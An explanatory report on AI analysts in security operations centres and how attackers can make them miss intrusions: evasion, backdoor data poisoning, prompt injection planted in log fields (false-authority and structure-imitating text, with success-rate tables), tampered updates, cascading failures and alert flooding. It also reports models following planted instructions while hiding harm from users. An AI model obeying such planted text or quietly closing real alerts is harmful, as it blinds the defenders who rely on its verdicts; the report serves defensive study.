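# Compromised AI security systems: hidden intrusions, false alerts and cascading failure

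## What is an AI security system, and what does a cascade mean here?

An AI security system, or AI defence for short, is a security system in which a machine-learning model detects threats, judges alerts or responds to them. Examples include spam filters and malware scanners that companies have run for years. The newest are language-model systems that review security records, write up findings and close cases, which used to be a junior employee's work.

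Most AI security systems are part of a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. To stay hidden, an intruder used to have to evade the team, but may now only need to evade the software whose verdicts the team relies on. If other software relies on the same verdicts, one wrong verdict can cause damage in several places.

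### The path of one suspicious login

John Hubbard, an instructor at the security training institute SANS, divides the work of every security operations center (SOC) into the same five stages: collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts (quickly sorting those that need work from those that don't), investigating, and responding. A single login can go through all five stages.

Suppose someone signs in to a payments clerk's account at three in the morning, with the right password, from a country where the clerk has never worked. The sign-in service records the time, the account, the network address and the type of device. Records like this, together with data from sensors on laptops and servers, are called telemetry, and all detection depends on it. Organisations usually gather it in one searchable store, called a SIEM (security information and event management system).

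A detector turns telemetry into alerts. It may be a fixed rule, such as "new country plus new device", or a model that has learned the clerk's habits and scores each login by how much it differs from them. Either way, somebody has to choose a threshold, and a threshold that misses fewer intrusions will raise more false alarms. In this case, someone has spent the evening using the same network address to try one common password on two hundred accounts (password spraying), and the detector raises an alert.

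Security teams depend heavily on that kind of alert. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked SOC staff what triggers a response from their team. Alerts from software on laptops and servers were the most common trigger at 86%, followed by automated SIEM alerts at 78% and user reports at 77%. Evidence from proactive hunting, where analysts look for intruders without a prompt, was less common at 63%.

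The alert next reaches an AI analyst, a language-model system that investigates alerts and closes, escalates or acts on them. According to *Agentic SOC explained*, a guide from the threat-detection vendor Vectra AI, nearly all published designs share one loop. The system adds context about the account and the machine, forms a hypothesis (the clerk is travelling, or somebody has stolen the password), runs queries to test it, and revises it as results come back. It then classifies the alert as benign, suspicious or malicious and explains why in writing. Older automation only follows steps that a person wrote in advance, and it tends to fail on cases those steps don't cover.

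If the AI analyst escalates the case, a human analyst reads the write-up, perhaps phones the clerk, and decides what to do. Possible responses include ending the session, locking the account, or disconnecting a laptop from the network. A response is automatic when software carries it out without waiting for a person.

### Where AI already decides alone

At the 2026 RSA Conference, a security industry event, Microsoft (2026) announced that its agent for judging suspicious emails would also judge alerts about identities and cloud systems. Microsoft's documentation lists password spraying among the identity alerts. Support for identity alerts is still in preview, while the email version is generally available. The agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears. If it judges the alert malicious, the incident stays open for a human analyst. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it marks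 the alert as a false positive and resolves it.

Under that division of labour, people review only the cases that the agent calls real. The cases it calls harmless leave the queue, and these would include any missed attack, meaning malicious activity that the defence does not flag or judges harmless. An analyst can go back and check, because the agent records its reasoning for every alert and Microsoft keeps audit logs. But the product's main appeal is that analysts mostly don't have to, since Microsoft reports that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails that users flag turn out to be harmless.

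Other products respond to threats as well as assessing them. Blackpoint Cyber's SOC agent, which was generally available by 10 July 2026, autonomously contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Such a product could shut out the three-o'clock intruder while the SOC's staff were all asleep, which is why people buy it. Elastic, another security software company, took a more cautious approach in a technical preview that Daws (2026) reported on 23 November in *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*. Its agents investigate alerts and propose responses with supporting evidence.

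It is harder to tell how many organisations let AI decide alone, because the surveys ask different things. Of Crowley's 444 respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined SOC workflow and 43% informally. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of 250 security leaders and practitioners run AI in their SOC, and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. The wording probably explains most of the gap between 79% and 40%, since an analyst who pastes a log entry into a chatbot is using AI even if the SOC doesn't run it.

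Vectra AI reports that 57% of the teams in that 40% require a person to review every verdict before closure, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, and 5% have no formal validation. In 44% of the teams, the AI recommends steps that a person then carries out. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, 13% extend this to medium-risk actions, and 13% limit it to read-only triage. These percentages are based on about 100 respondents (40% of 250), so the 5% is about five. Prophet Security, the company behind the survey, sells AI analysts and would have a commercial interest in overstating their autonomy, which makes the modest numbers easier to believe.

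Full autonomy is a minority practice in late 2026. Vectra AI places typical deployments at the two levels just above manual work on a five-level scale, where AI either supports decisions or acts with human approval. But requiring a person to review everything is only as effective as the review itself, and automation bias can turn approval into a formality. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's verdict, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

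### Silence, false reassurance and false alarm

An AI defence can let the payments clerk's employer down in three ways, and each leaves different traces.

The system can go silent, so that the login produces no alert, or produces one that no person or software examines. To analysts in the SOC, this looks much like a period without attacks. The causes are often mundane. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent running under an ordinary user account stops working when that account's authentication expires, and it skips any alert that a tuning rule has already resolved. An attacker can also try to silence the system by stopping the telemetry.

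It can also report that all is well while the intrusion proceeds. The AI analyst examines the login, attributes it to business travel and closes the alert with a neat explanation. The attack is missed, just as it would be if the system had stayed silent, but this is arguably worse for the SOC. Someone who expects data can notice a gap, but anyone who later looks up the clerk's account will find a closed case with an explanation, and the question will seem settled. Crowley has this danger in mind when warning of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

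The system can also raise false alerts about activity that is harmless or never happened. Even a few can waste an analyst's morning, and a large number delays work on real alerts. In alert flooding, an attacker deliberately causes false alerts to create this delay. Where the response is automatic, a false alert does direct harm, such as when software locks the clerk out of the payments system even though there is no intruder.

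### Inaccurate, or compromised?

All of this can happen without an attacker. AI analysts get verdicts wrong, and their users know it. Vectra AI reports that in the Prophet Security survey, only 30% of teams running AI said its verdicts agreed with those of experienced analysts at least 90% of the time, and 22% said they agreed 50% to 69% of the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* reports that in a separate SANS survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45% a year earlier.

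A defence is compromised when an attacker can steer its verdicts so that it makes the mistakes the attacker needs. A defence that is merely inaccurate also makes mistakes, but those depend on its training and chance.

Accuracy figures do not distinguish a chance error from one that an intruder caused and can repeat. Suppose an AI analyst judges 10,000 alerts in a month, 20 of which concern real intrusions, and its only mistake is to close one of those 20. Its accuracy is 99.99%, and it has caught 19 of the 20 intrusions, whatever the reason for the mistake. If the miss was bad luck, the next intruder has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of going undetected, but an intruder who caused the miss and can do so again is almost certain to go undetected.

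One grey area is an intruder who learns what activity a detector misses and deliberately keeps to it, without altering the system. Under the definition above, this counts as compromise once the intruder can rely on those misses, because the intruder can then choose the detector's verdict, which is what matters to the SOC.

The damage depends heavily on how the attacker gained that power. An attacker who controls the system itself, through an administrator's login or a tampered component, can switch off detectors, rewrite rules and use every permission the system has. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, covers several routes to this control in its list of risks for AI agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by the list's co-lead, describes agents that load poisoned tools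 or models from outside suppliers (entry ASI04) and compromised agents that behave like insiders working for the attacker (ASI10).

Someone who controls only what the system reads doesn't need a login. Security data contains a lot of text written by outsiders, such as email bodies, file names and whatever people type into a username box. Prompt injection means planting text in such data so that a language model treats it as an instruction or as trusted evidence. The attacker can then make the agent do only what its permissions allow. For identity alerts, Microsoft's agent needs permission to read security data and manage alerts, so an attacker who fooled it might get an alert closed but could not use those permissions to lock an account. An attacker could do more with an agent that has permission to contain threats.

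Memory blurs this boundary. Sotiropoulos describes memory and context poisoning (ASI06), in which an agent stores planted content and acts on it weeks later, so that something it once read becomes part of how it works. Microsoft's agent also stores lessons, but only for email alerts and only when an authorised analyst chooses to save them. On the security company Panther's platform, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March, every triage outcome becomes a label that automatically tunes the detection logic. Correct verdicts improve the detector, but a wrong one may train it to miss the next similar intrusion. If an attacker deliberately caused that wrong verdict, this would be data poisoning, the corruption of the data from which a model learns.

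### What counts as a cascade

That last example is a small cascade, since one component's mistake damaged another. On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which lists cascading failures as entry ASI08. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describes false signals spreading through automated pipelines with growing effect. In Sotiropoulos's slides, under a "release candidate" label, the entry defines a cascading failure in AI agents as one fault, or one malicious event, that "propagates across interlinked agents, amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions".

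Under this definition, a cascade can start with an ordinary fault as well as an attack, but the failure must be amplified. A bad verdict that affects only one closed case is a failure but not a cascade. SC Media's summary of the OWASP document adds visible symptoms, including rapid propagation, spread from one customer's systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger the same unsafe action.

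OWASP gives an example from cyber defence. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack, either because the model hallucinated the threat or because somebody injected a false alert. Downstream agents accept the alert as authoritative and escalate it through their automated playbooks. They shut down services and isolate parts of the network, so the organisation causes its own outage without any real attack.

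In that scenario the harm spreads through actions, but a missed attack spreads harm mainly through inaction. The account stays open, no one warns the neighbouring team, and the response software is not triggered. People pass the error along, as do agents. A wider definition of a cascade therefore suits security work better. Under this definition, a cascade is a chain in which one component's failure causes or worsens failures in others. A component may be an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person.

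In a cascade, one failure causes another. If two companies' detectors both miss the clerk's intruder because they run on the same flawed model, neither miss caused the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It needs a different remedy, because breaking the connection between the two detectors would not have prevented either miss.

### A chain of five links

The following case is invented. It carries on from the clerk's login, and each link depends on the one before it.

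The first link is entry, when the intruder signs in to the clerk's account with a password found by password spraying. The telemetry records the login, and the detector raises an alert.

The second link is a wrong verdict. The AI analyst attributes the login to business travel and closes the alert. The model may simply have made a mistake, or the intruder may have planted misleading text in the records.

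The third link is human acceptance. An analyst on the morning shift checks a sample of the night's closed cases, reads the explanation for this one, finds it plausible and moves on.

In the fourth link, spread, the intruder writes to colleagues from the clerk's mailbox and gets into two more accounts. Both logins raise alerts, but the AI analyst closes them, partly because the earlier case was recorded as harmless. The detector, which learns from closed cases, now gives less weight to logins of this kind. The automatic response does nothing because there is no open incident.

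The fifth link is late discovery. Nineteen days later, a supplier calls to ask why nobody has paid an invoice that the company's books show as settled. The SOC traces the payment to the clerk's account and finds that the alert from the first night was closed within minutes. It now has to work out which of the other alert closures since then it can still trust.

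## How can an attacker make an AI defence miss or hide an intrusion?

In the invented case, the damage began when the AI analyst attributed the clerk's login to business travel. An attacker can cause such a mistake in four ways: disguise the activity so that the model misjudges it, corrupt the model's training data, plant text in logs that a language model reads, or tamper with the defence's sensors and updates. Anyone who can reach a company's website can try disguise or planted text. Tampering with sensors or updates usually requires a break-in first, although that may be at a supplier. The access needed to corrupt training data falls somewhere in between, depending on where the data comes from.

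### Disguising the activity

To disguise an intrusion, intruders need only control their own behaviour and have some idea of what the detector measures. Whoever stole the clerk's password could rent a network address in the clerk's home town and sign in at ten in the morning. Most of what made the login look odd would be gone, and it would look to the SOC like part of an ordinary working day.

An attacker with a copy of a machine-learning detector can calculate which small change to an input would most alter its verdict, as Smith and Ingram (2025) explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. Without a copy, the attacker can send the detector many inputs and infer from its responses where it draws the line between malicious and harmless activity. Smith and Ingram doubt that many real attacks work this way. An attacker who already has access to the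 surrounding system often finds it easier to attack that system instead.

In an experiment at the defence company Thales, slightly changing one traffic statistic made an AI detector miss most attack traffic. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, trained a neural network to sort network flows into harmless traffic and several kinds of attack. A flow is a statistical record of one connection, including its duration, packet counts and the gaps between packets. The researchers changed one statistic at a time in the attack flows and looked for the smallest change that made the network classify about 80% of them as harmless. Shifting the statistic for how uneven the gaps between outgoing packets were by less than half a unit on the normalised scale was enough. Three other timing statistics needed a shift of less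 than one unit.

The researchers had poisoned this network through a different statistic, but they report that clean networks are often highly sensitive too. A bigger caveat is that they edited numbers in a table. Someone sending real packets can hardly change how uneven the gaps between them are without changing the other timing statistics too, and the attack still has to work. For example, a password-guessing program that slows down to look human tries fewer passwords in the same time.

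This suggests that the main countermeasure is to build detection on things that an attacker can't easily change. *NLLog* (2026), which presents a detector for system logs, notes that an attacker can choose the variable parts of a log entry, such as file names and network addresses, but not the fixed wording that the program writes around them. A second detector that uses different data helps for a similar reason. A login that seems to come from the clerk's home town may still come from a laptop that the company has never seen.

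### Poisoning what the model learns

Data poisoning happens before an intrusion and causes the detector to make mistakes without further help, whereas a disguise has to work at every step. The attacker must get altered records into the data on which the model trains. Some attackers may only want to make the model worse in general, for instance by giving training examples the wrong labels. With a backdoor, which is more useful to an intruder, the model learns to treat a hidden trigger as a sign of harmless activity, whatever else is going on. The detector still passes all its usual tests, because the tests don't contain the trigger.

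An attacker can do this by altering very few training records. Spelter and colleagues used a public research dataset with more than 80 statistics for each flow and made one or two of those statistics the trigger. When they altered 0.001% of the training data, 28% of brute-force attacks (rapid password guessing) that carried the trigger passed as harmless. The share rose to 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. In a training set of ten million records, 0.002% would be 200 records. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%, so anyone monitoring only that figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

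The trigger failed nearly three times in four in this test, so the result doesn't support the paper's headline claim that a poisoning rate of 0.001% is enough. But when the researchers poisoned two packet-rate statistics together, the trigger worked almost every time, even at the lowest rates they tried.

Spelter and colleagues inserted the poisoned records themselves, so their result shows how many records an attacker needs but not how hard it is to get them into the training data. An outsider might manage it if the detector retrains on recent traffic and treats everything it didn't flag as normal. The attacker could send a company's public servers a stream of connections that carry the trigger and do nothing else, then wait for the next retraining. If networks share training data, a weakly guarded network can contaminate the others. Attackers could also tamper with the datasets or ready-made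 models that many organisations download because, as Smith and Ingram point out, collecting and labelling enough data is expensive. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them. Those models carried ordinary malware and had not been trained to give wrong verdicts, but a poisoned detector could be distributed the same way.

The main countermeasure is a small set of records that the team has good reason to trust. Spelter and colleagues trained a second network on such a set and compared how the two networks responded to changes in each statistic. In one test, the poisoned statistic had the highest drift score, 1.07, against 0.67 for the runner-up. In another it came a close second, so a team would have needed to investigate more than one statistic. The researchers then removed the neurons that responded most to the trigger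 and briefly retrained the network on clean data. This cut the trigger's success rate to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning levels. At the fifth, 0.005%, 26% of the triggered attacks still got through, and the researchers don't claim a complete fix.

They tested only one dataset and one type of model. The type probably matters, because *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) retrained four types on poisoned data and found that some withstood it better. Teams can also limit how often live data reaches the model. The detector in *NLLog* fixes its word weights at training time, so an attacker's log entries can't shift them until somebody retrains it.

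### Planting text in the logs

An AI analyst has a weakness that older detectors don't, because it reads text and may follow instructions in it. The attacker needs only one logged field that outsiders can fill in, such as the username box. Web servers also log the address a visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser sends, so a single request can carry both an attack and text that tells the AI the attack is harmless. If the AI follows that text, the defender sees a plausible verdict with a tidy explanation.

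Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well this works. They assumed an attacker with no password and no inside access, who knows that a language model will read the logs but not how the defender has instructed it. For each condition they used 200 synthetic log entries modelled on two public research datasets. Of these, 120 recorded attacks such as database injection and the use of stolen passwords, and 80 were harmless. In each malicious entry, they planted text in one field that an outsider can control. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

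The planted text came in four styles. One was a direct command to ignore earlier instructions. Another falsely claimed the authority of a security team member. A third imitated the log's structure so that the record seemed to end early, with a verdict already attached. The fourth disguised a command as encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang tried every style on every task under four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions. At the lowest level, the model received the log fields as plain text. At the "tags" level, each field sat between markers, and the model's instructions described the contents as untrusted data. "Tags and filter" added a program that blanked out suspicious phrases. "Fixed answers" kept the tags, left out the filter, and forced the output into a set form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

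Text dressed up as encoded data never worked. The table shows how often the other styles succeeded.

| Task and style of planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: blunt command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label: imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: blunt command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
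| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation: blunt command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation: imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Blunt commands are the best-known form of prompt injection, but they never got an attack labelled harmless. A SOC that tested its AI analyst only with these would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Pandey and Bhujang nearly made the opposite mistake, because a simple simulator they had built from older published results predicted that blunt commands would succeed 92% of the time with no defence. Published attack rates evidently go out of date quickly, and can become too high or too low.

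With no defence, false claims of authority led the model to label 82 of the 120 malicious entries (68%) harmless. Tags cut that rate to 15%, but it rose again to 33% with fixed answers, supposedly the strictest defence. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance, but 33% is harder to dismiss. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the false claim still reaches the model before it answers, and that a forced choice makes it label more doubtful cases harmless. They didn't test that explanation separately.

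Averaged over all tasks and styles, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. This average makes the defences look better than they are, because a quarter of it comes from encoded text, which never worked. A real attacker would choose the best style for the task. Even against fixed answers, the best style succeeded on 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

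### The summary that leaves out the attack

With no defence, text that imitated the log's structure spoiled 96% of the summaries, but none of them carried an explicit "harmless" label. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as spoiled if it followed the planted instruction, left out the attack, or reached a reassuring conclusion that the log contradicted.

An attacker can corrupt a summary more easily than a label, which is a single choice from a short list. To write a summary, the model has to choose which details to include and how to word any doubt, and planted text can influence both choices without dictating a verdict. For example, a summary of the clerk's login might correctly report the time, the account and the successful password, but leave out the attempts on two hundred accounts from the same address.

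Suppose the SOC has a safeguard that searches the AI analyst's output for known attacks marked as harmless. It would pass that summary, since there is no such mark to find. Pandey and Bhujang warn that a monitor of this kind would miss nearly all the successful attacks on summaries. (The one spoiled summary they print does call the traffic benign, so their figure of zero presumably rests on a stricter test than a search for the word.)

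An effective check has to start from the raw log, list the signs of attack in it, and confirm that the summary accounts for each one. Pandey and Bhujang similarly propose that the model should cite the specific fields behind any judgement that activity is harmless, and that it shouldn't be able to recommend doing nothing unless software can verify the evidence. Their rule would help more with labels than with summaries, because it wouldn't require citations from a summary that states no judgement.

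Planted text also seems to succeed more often when the model reads fewer entries at once. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs of a summariser that searches a store of logs and passes the most relevant entries to one of five small open models. The planted text was meant to make the summary name the attacker's email address as the incident contact. It succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall, but in 60.4% of runs with only ten entries, one of which carried the text. This is evidence that an outsider can control part of a summary, but not that they can hide an attack in it.

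Ten entries is a realistic number for an analyst who has narrowed the search to one suspicious account. Larger batches seemed safer, although some of the zero success rates there are weak evidence of safety. In one condition with 100 entries, the search never retrieved the planted entry, so the model never received its text. With 50 entries and one planted, the text reached the model every time, but the attack never succeeded.

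### Would a newer model resist?

Pandey and Bhujang tested one small model, now two years old, on synthetic logs. Real logs contain truncated fields and other clutter that might help or hinder an attacker. Their model also had no tools. An AI analyst that can run queries could have looked up the network address and found the other failed logins, but it would also encounter planted text in more places and could do more damage if it followed instructions in that text.

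The closest test of newer models on security work shows a similar pattern. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 each handle 40 simulated incidents in which some of the evidence contained planted text. Obvious attempts worked 0% to 7% of the time, depending on the model. Text written to fit the context worked 15% to 25% of the time, and elaborate or multilingual text worked at most 10% of the time. Forty incidents per model are too few to rank the four reliably, but context-fitted text worked most often on all of them. Barnes counted actions based on details found only in the planted text, so the rates don't directly measure missed attacks.

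*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-4o-mini, on ordinary computer work such as fixing software and managing files, with planted text in the material the models had to read. A language model acting as judge found that the attack succeeded in 33.8% of runs with GPT-4o-mini, 26.3% with GPT-5 and 12.6% with GPT-5.4. When the researchers looked for physical traces of the attack instead, the rates were 27.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 19.6% for GPT-5.4, a much smaller improvement. Newer models were not always safer, since a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst result, at 41.9%.

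When GPT-5 followed instructions in planted text, it often treated them as part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs, whether or not the attack worked, so a user would often have had little reason to look closer. In a public contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, an attack counted as successful only if the model did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Across more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

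Some of the AI developers' own figures are even lower. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that instructions hidden in content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks by a user. The surrounding safeguards can matter more than the model. VentureBeat (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. A SOC that builds its own AI analyst on the bare model may not get those safeguards.

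A success rate of a few percent is less reassuring when an attacker can easily try again. If every try had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker who made twenty would succeed at least once about 54% of the time. Real tries are not independent, and each failure could alert somebody. Repetition can also make an attack less effective. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's batches of ten, success dropped from 60.4% with one planted entry to 13.6% with several.

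All of these percentages depend on how the researchers scored the attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a small open model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. Correcting the scoring errors reduced the rate to 0%, even though the model had read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks. In another case, the scorer counted any use of the attacker's chosen tool as a success, whatever the model did with it, which gave a rate of 21.7% instead of the true 1.2%. High reported rates for small models are therefore especially suspect.

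Small models still matter because a SOC has an enormous volume of logs and may not want to pay for the best model to read them. Some organisations also run models on their own machines to keep security data in-house. A good 2026 model with safeguards is probably much harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini was, but text that fits its surroundings still works often enough for a patient attacker to succeed.

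### Filtering the text and limiting its effect

The main countermeasure is to treat any text an outsider could have written as evidence, never as instructions. This is hard to enforce because a language model receives both as one stream of text. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) places the most important boundary where the SIEM passes an alert to the model. Raw logs and threat feeds are both untrusted. Threat feeds are shared lists of suspicious addresses and files that a SIEM consults automatically, and some accept public submissions. An attacker could submit an entry with planted text in its description, and the text would have no effect until an unrelated alert made the SIEM look up that entry.

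The researchers tested two defences against 20 planted texts. A filter based on fixed rules, placed where raw logs enter the SIEM, caught three. A guardrail between the SIEM and the AI analyst, which asked a language model whether the alert contained an attempt at manipulation, caught 18. One of the two it missed took over the AI analyst. The sample is small, and because the reported catches all involve planted text, they don't indicate how many clean alerts the guardrail would block. Fixed rules can still cut off oversized entries meant to overwhelm the model, with little computation.

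Off-the-shelf filters have performed poorly on logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether log text could make AI agents run commands. Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although the filters detected the same texts when they were presented alone. Nguyen and colleagues found that two guard models cut attack success only from 58.2% to about 44% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. Telling the agent not to follow any instructions in the material it read cut the rate to 14.3%, but made one of the agent models noticeably worse at its work.

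Another approach accepts that some text will get through and limits its effects. The design in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) lets the model choose only from a closed list of actions, and other software checks each part of the resulting command before anything runs. This should prevent a manipulated AI analyst from wrecking a server. It offers much less protection against missed attacks, because doing nothing is always permitted. The output check by Gazani and colleagues includes "none" among its approved actions, so a well-formed answer that wrongly closes the case could pass.

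### Interfering with sensors and updates

An attacker can also interfere with the telemetry itself, which disguise, poisoning and planted text leave intact, or with the updates that keep a security tool working. This requires control of, for example, a laptop's administrator account, the connection that carries its logs to the SIEM, or a supplier's update server. The defender may see nothing unusual, and the tool may even appear to be working perfectly.

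The documented case from 2026 involves eScan, which is an ordinary antivirus product, not an AI defence. On 20 January, some customers received malware through eScan's update system. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into a regional update server and replaced one of the antivirus program's components. The replacement tried to exempt the main Windows and program folders from scanning. It also blocked further updates, so eScan's maker, MicroWorld Technologies, could not send an automatic repair. A second malicious component kept changing the recorded date of the last update to the current date, so anyone who opened the program to check would have seen a recent date even though no updates were arriving.

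On Kaspersky's test machine, the antivirus blocked one of these changes, but updates still failed. The error window showed a message that the operation had completed successfully. Kaspersky found infection attempts on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia, but it counts only machines that send it data.

According to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026), the server delivered the malicious update for about two hours, and MicroWorld says it isolated the affected systems within an hour and took its update service offline for more than eight hours. Accounts differ on who noticed the attack first. MicroWorld says its own monitoring detected it, while the security company Morphisec says it flagged the update and contacted MicroWorld. Kaspersky considers the attack easy to detect because the intruders used common techniques, even though security software's privileges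 on a computer would have let them hide much more deeply.

The main defence against bad updates is to verify each one before it runs. The malicious eScan file had a fake, invalid digital signature, so a strict check should have rejected it. Customers who had already installed it needed a repair tool from MicroWorld's technical support because automatic updates no longer worked.

An AI defence depends on sensors and updates, just as an antivirus program does. It can also fail in a new way, because an AI analyst that searches for evidence may close an alert when it finds none, even if the reason is that an intruder stopped the laptop from sending logs. Experiments on AI detectors often leave this possibility out. *NLLog*, for instance, assumes that nobody disables logging or alters the detector. That assumption is reasonable for an experiment, but a good score under it doesn't show how well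 the detector would work if an intruder turned off logging first. The omission could be serious, since Smith and Ingram consider attacks on the surrounding system often more practical than inputs designed to fool the model.

Defenders can at least detect missing telemetry from outside the affected machines. A SIEM can compare the machines that should be reporting with those that are, without relying on the machines' own status reports. eScan's customers could not rely on the date shown on screen, but a record kept elsewhere of which computers had downloaded updates could have revealed the missing ones.

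## How do false alerts help a real attack succeed?

An intruder who can't stop an alert from appearing may still succeed if nobody reads it in time. When the American retailer Target was breached, security tools raised alerts, but the security operations center (SOC) missed them and failed to stop the attack, according to *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* by Yang, Chen and colleagues. Most alerts turn out to be harmless even on an ordinary day, and an attacker can add thousands more to make the real one harder to find.

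### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained that false alerts outnumber real ones even when the detector is good, because only a tiny share of events in computer security are malicious. People tend to forget this share, called the base rate, when they judge what a warning means.

Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, 20 of them malicious. The detector flags 99% of the malicious events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 20 true alerts (99% of 20) and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,980). The share of alerts that are real is therefore:

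19.8 / (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

An analyst who opens an alert has about a one-in-fifty chance of finding an attack, although the detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change that chance. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 17%, and cutting the rate to 0.001% would raise it to about 66%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives a longer version with nearly the same figures and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness.

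The share of alerts linked to real attacks can be much lower in a real SOC. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that a network monitor raised over four years at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois. Its SOC of nine people received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were linked to successful attacks, a share about 200 times smaller than in the example. The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, so a typical company might see fewer alerts.

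Many of the other alerts were correct detections. At least 27% concerned attacks that had failed, and 49% were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. *99% False Positives*, an interview study of 21 security practitioners by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, likewise found that practitioners attributed most "false positives" to benign triggers. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove these alerts, because recognising them as harmless requires knowledge of the organisation.

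Vendors also publish figures on alert volume, but these are harder to check. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) covers 16.9 million alerts from unnamed customers. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) came from the customers' own use of AI tools, and the monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The article classes 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise and 0.02%, or about 15, as real attacks. Coding agents routinely read stored passwords and open network tunnels, as intruders do. If the trend is typical, attackers will have more harmless activity to hide in without having to create it.

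### Flooding the queue

Suppose the company's team can examine 1,200 alerts a day. Normally about 1,020 arrive, so the team examines them all. Then an attacker causes 3,000 extra false alerts, which brings the total to 4,020. If the team picks 1,200 at random, each alert has about a 30% chance of being examined that day.

An intrusion that raises a single alert therefore goes unseen that day about 70% of the time. Flooding works less well for intrusions that raise more alerts, because the team needs to find only one of them. An intrusion that raises five alerts goes wholly unseen only about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). To hide it as well as the single-alert intrusion, the attacker would need about 16,500 extra alerts instead of 3,000.

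This calculation assumes that an analyst who opens a real alert recognises it. It also assumes, optimistically, that every intrusion is visible in the queue. In November 2021, an intruder at the Illinois centre took over a database server and used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords, setting off about 1,100 alerts. But four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert data were undetectable from network alerts.

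An alert that the team doesn't reach today may still be examined later. But a one-day flood leaves 2,820 alerts unexamined, and the team can examine only 180 a day beyond its normal load. Clearing the backlog would take almost 16 days, even if the attacker sent no more false alerts. An intruder who wants to steal a payment from the clerk's account may need a delay of only one day.

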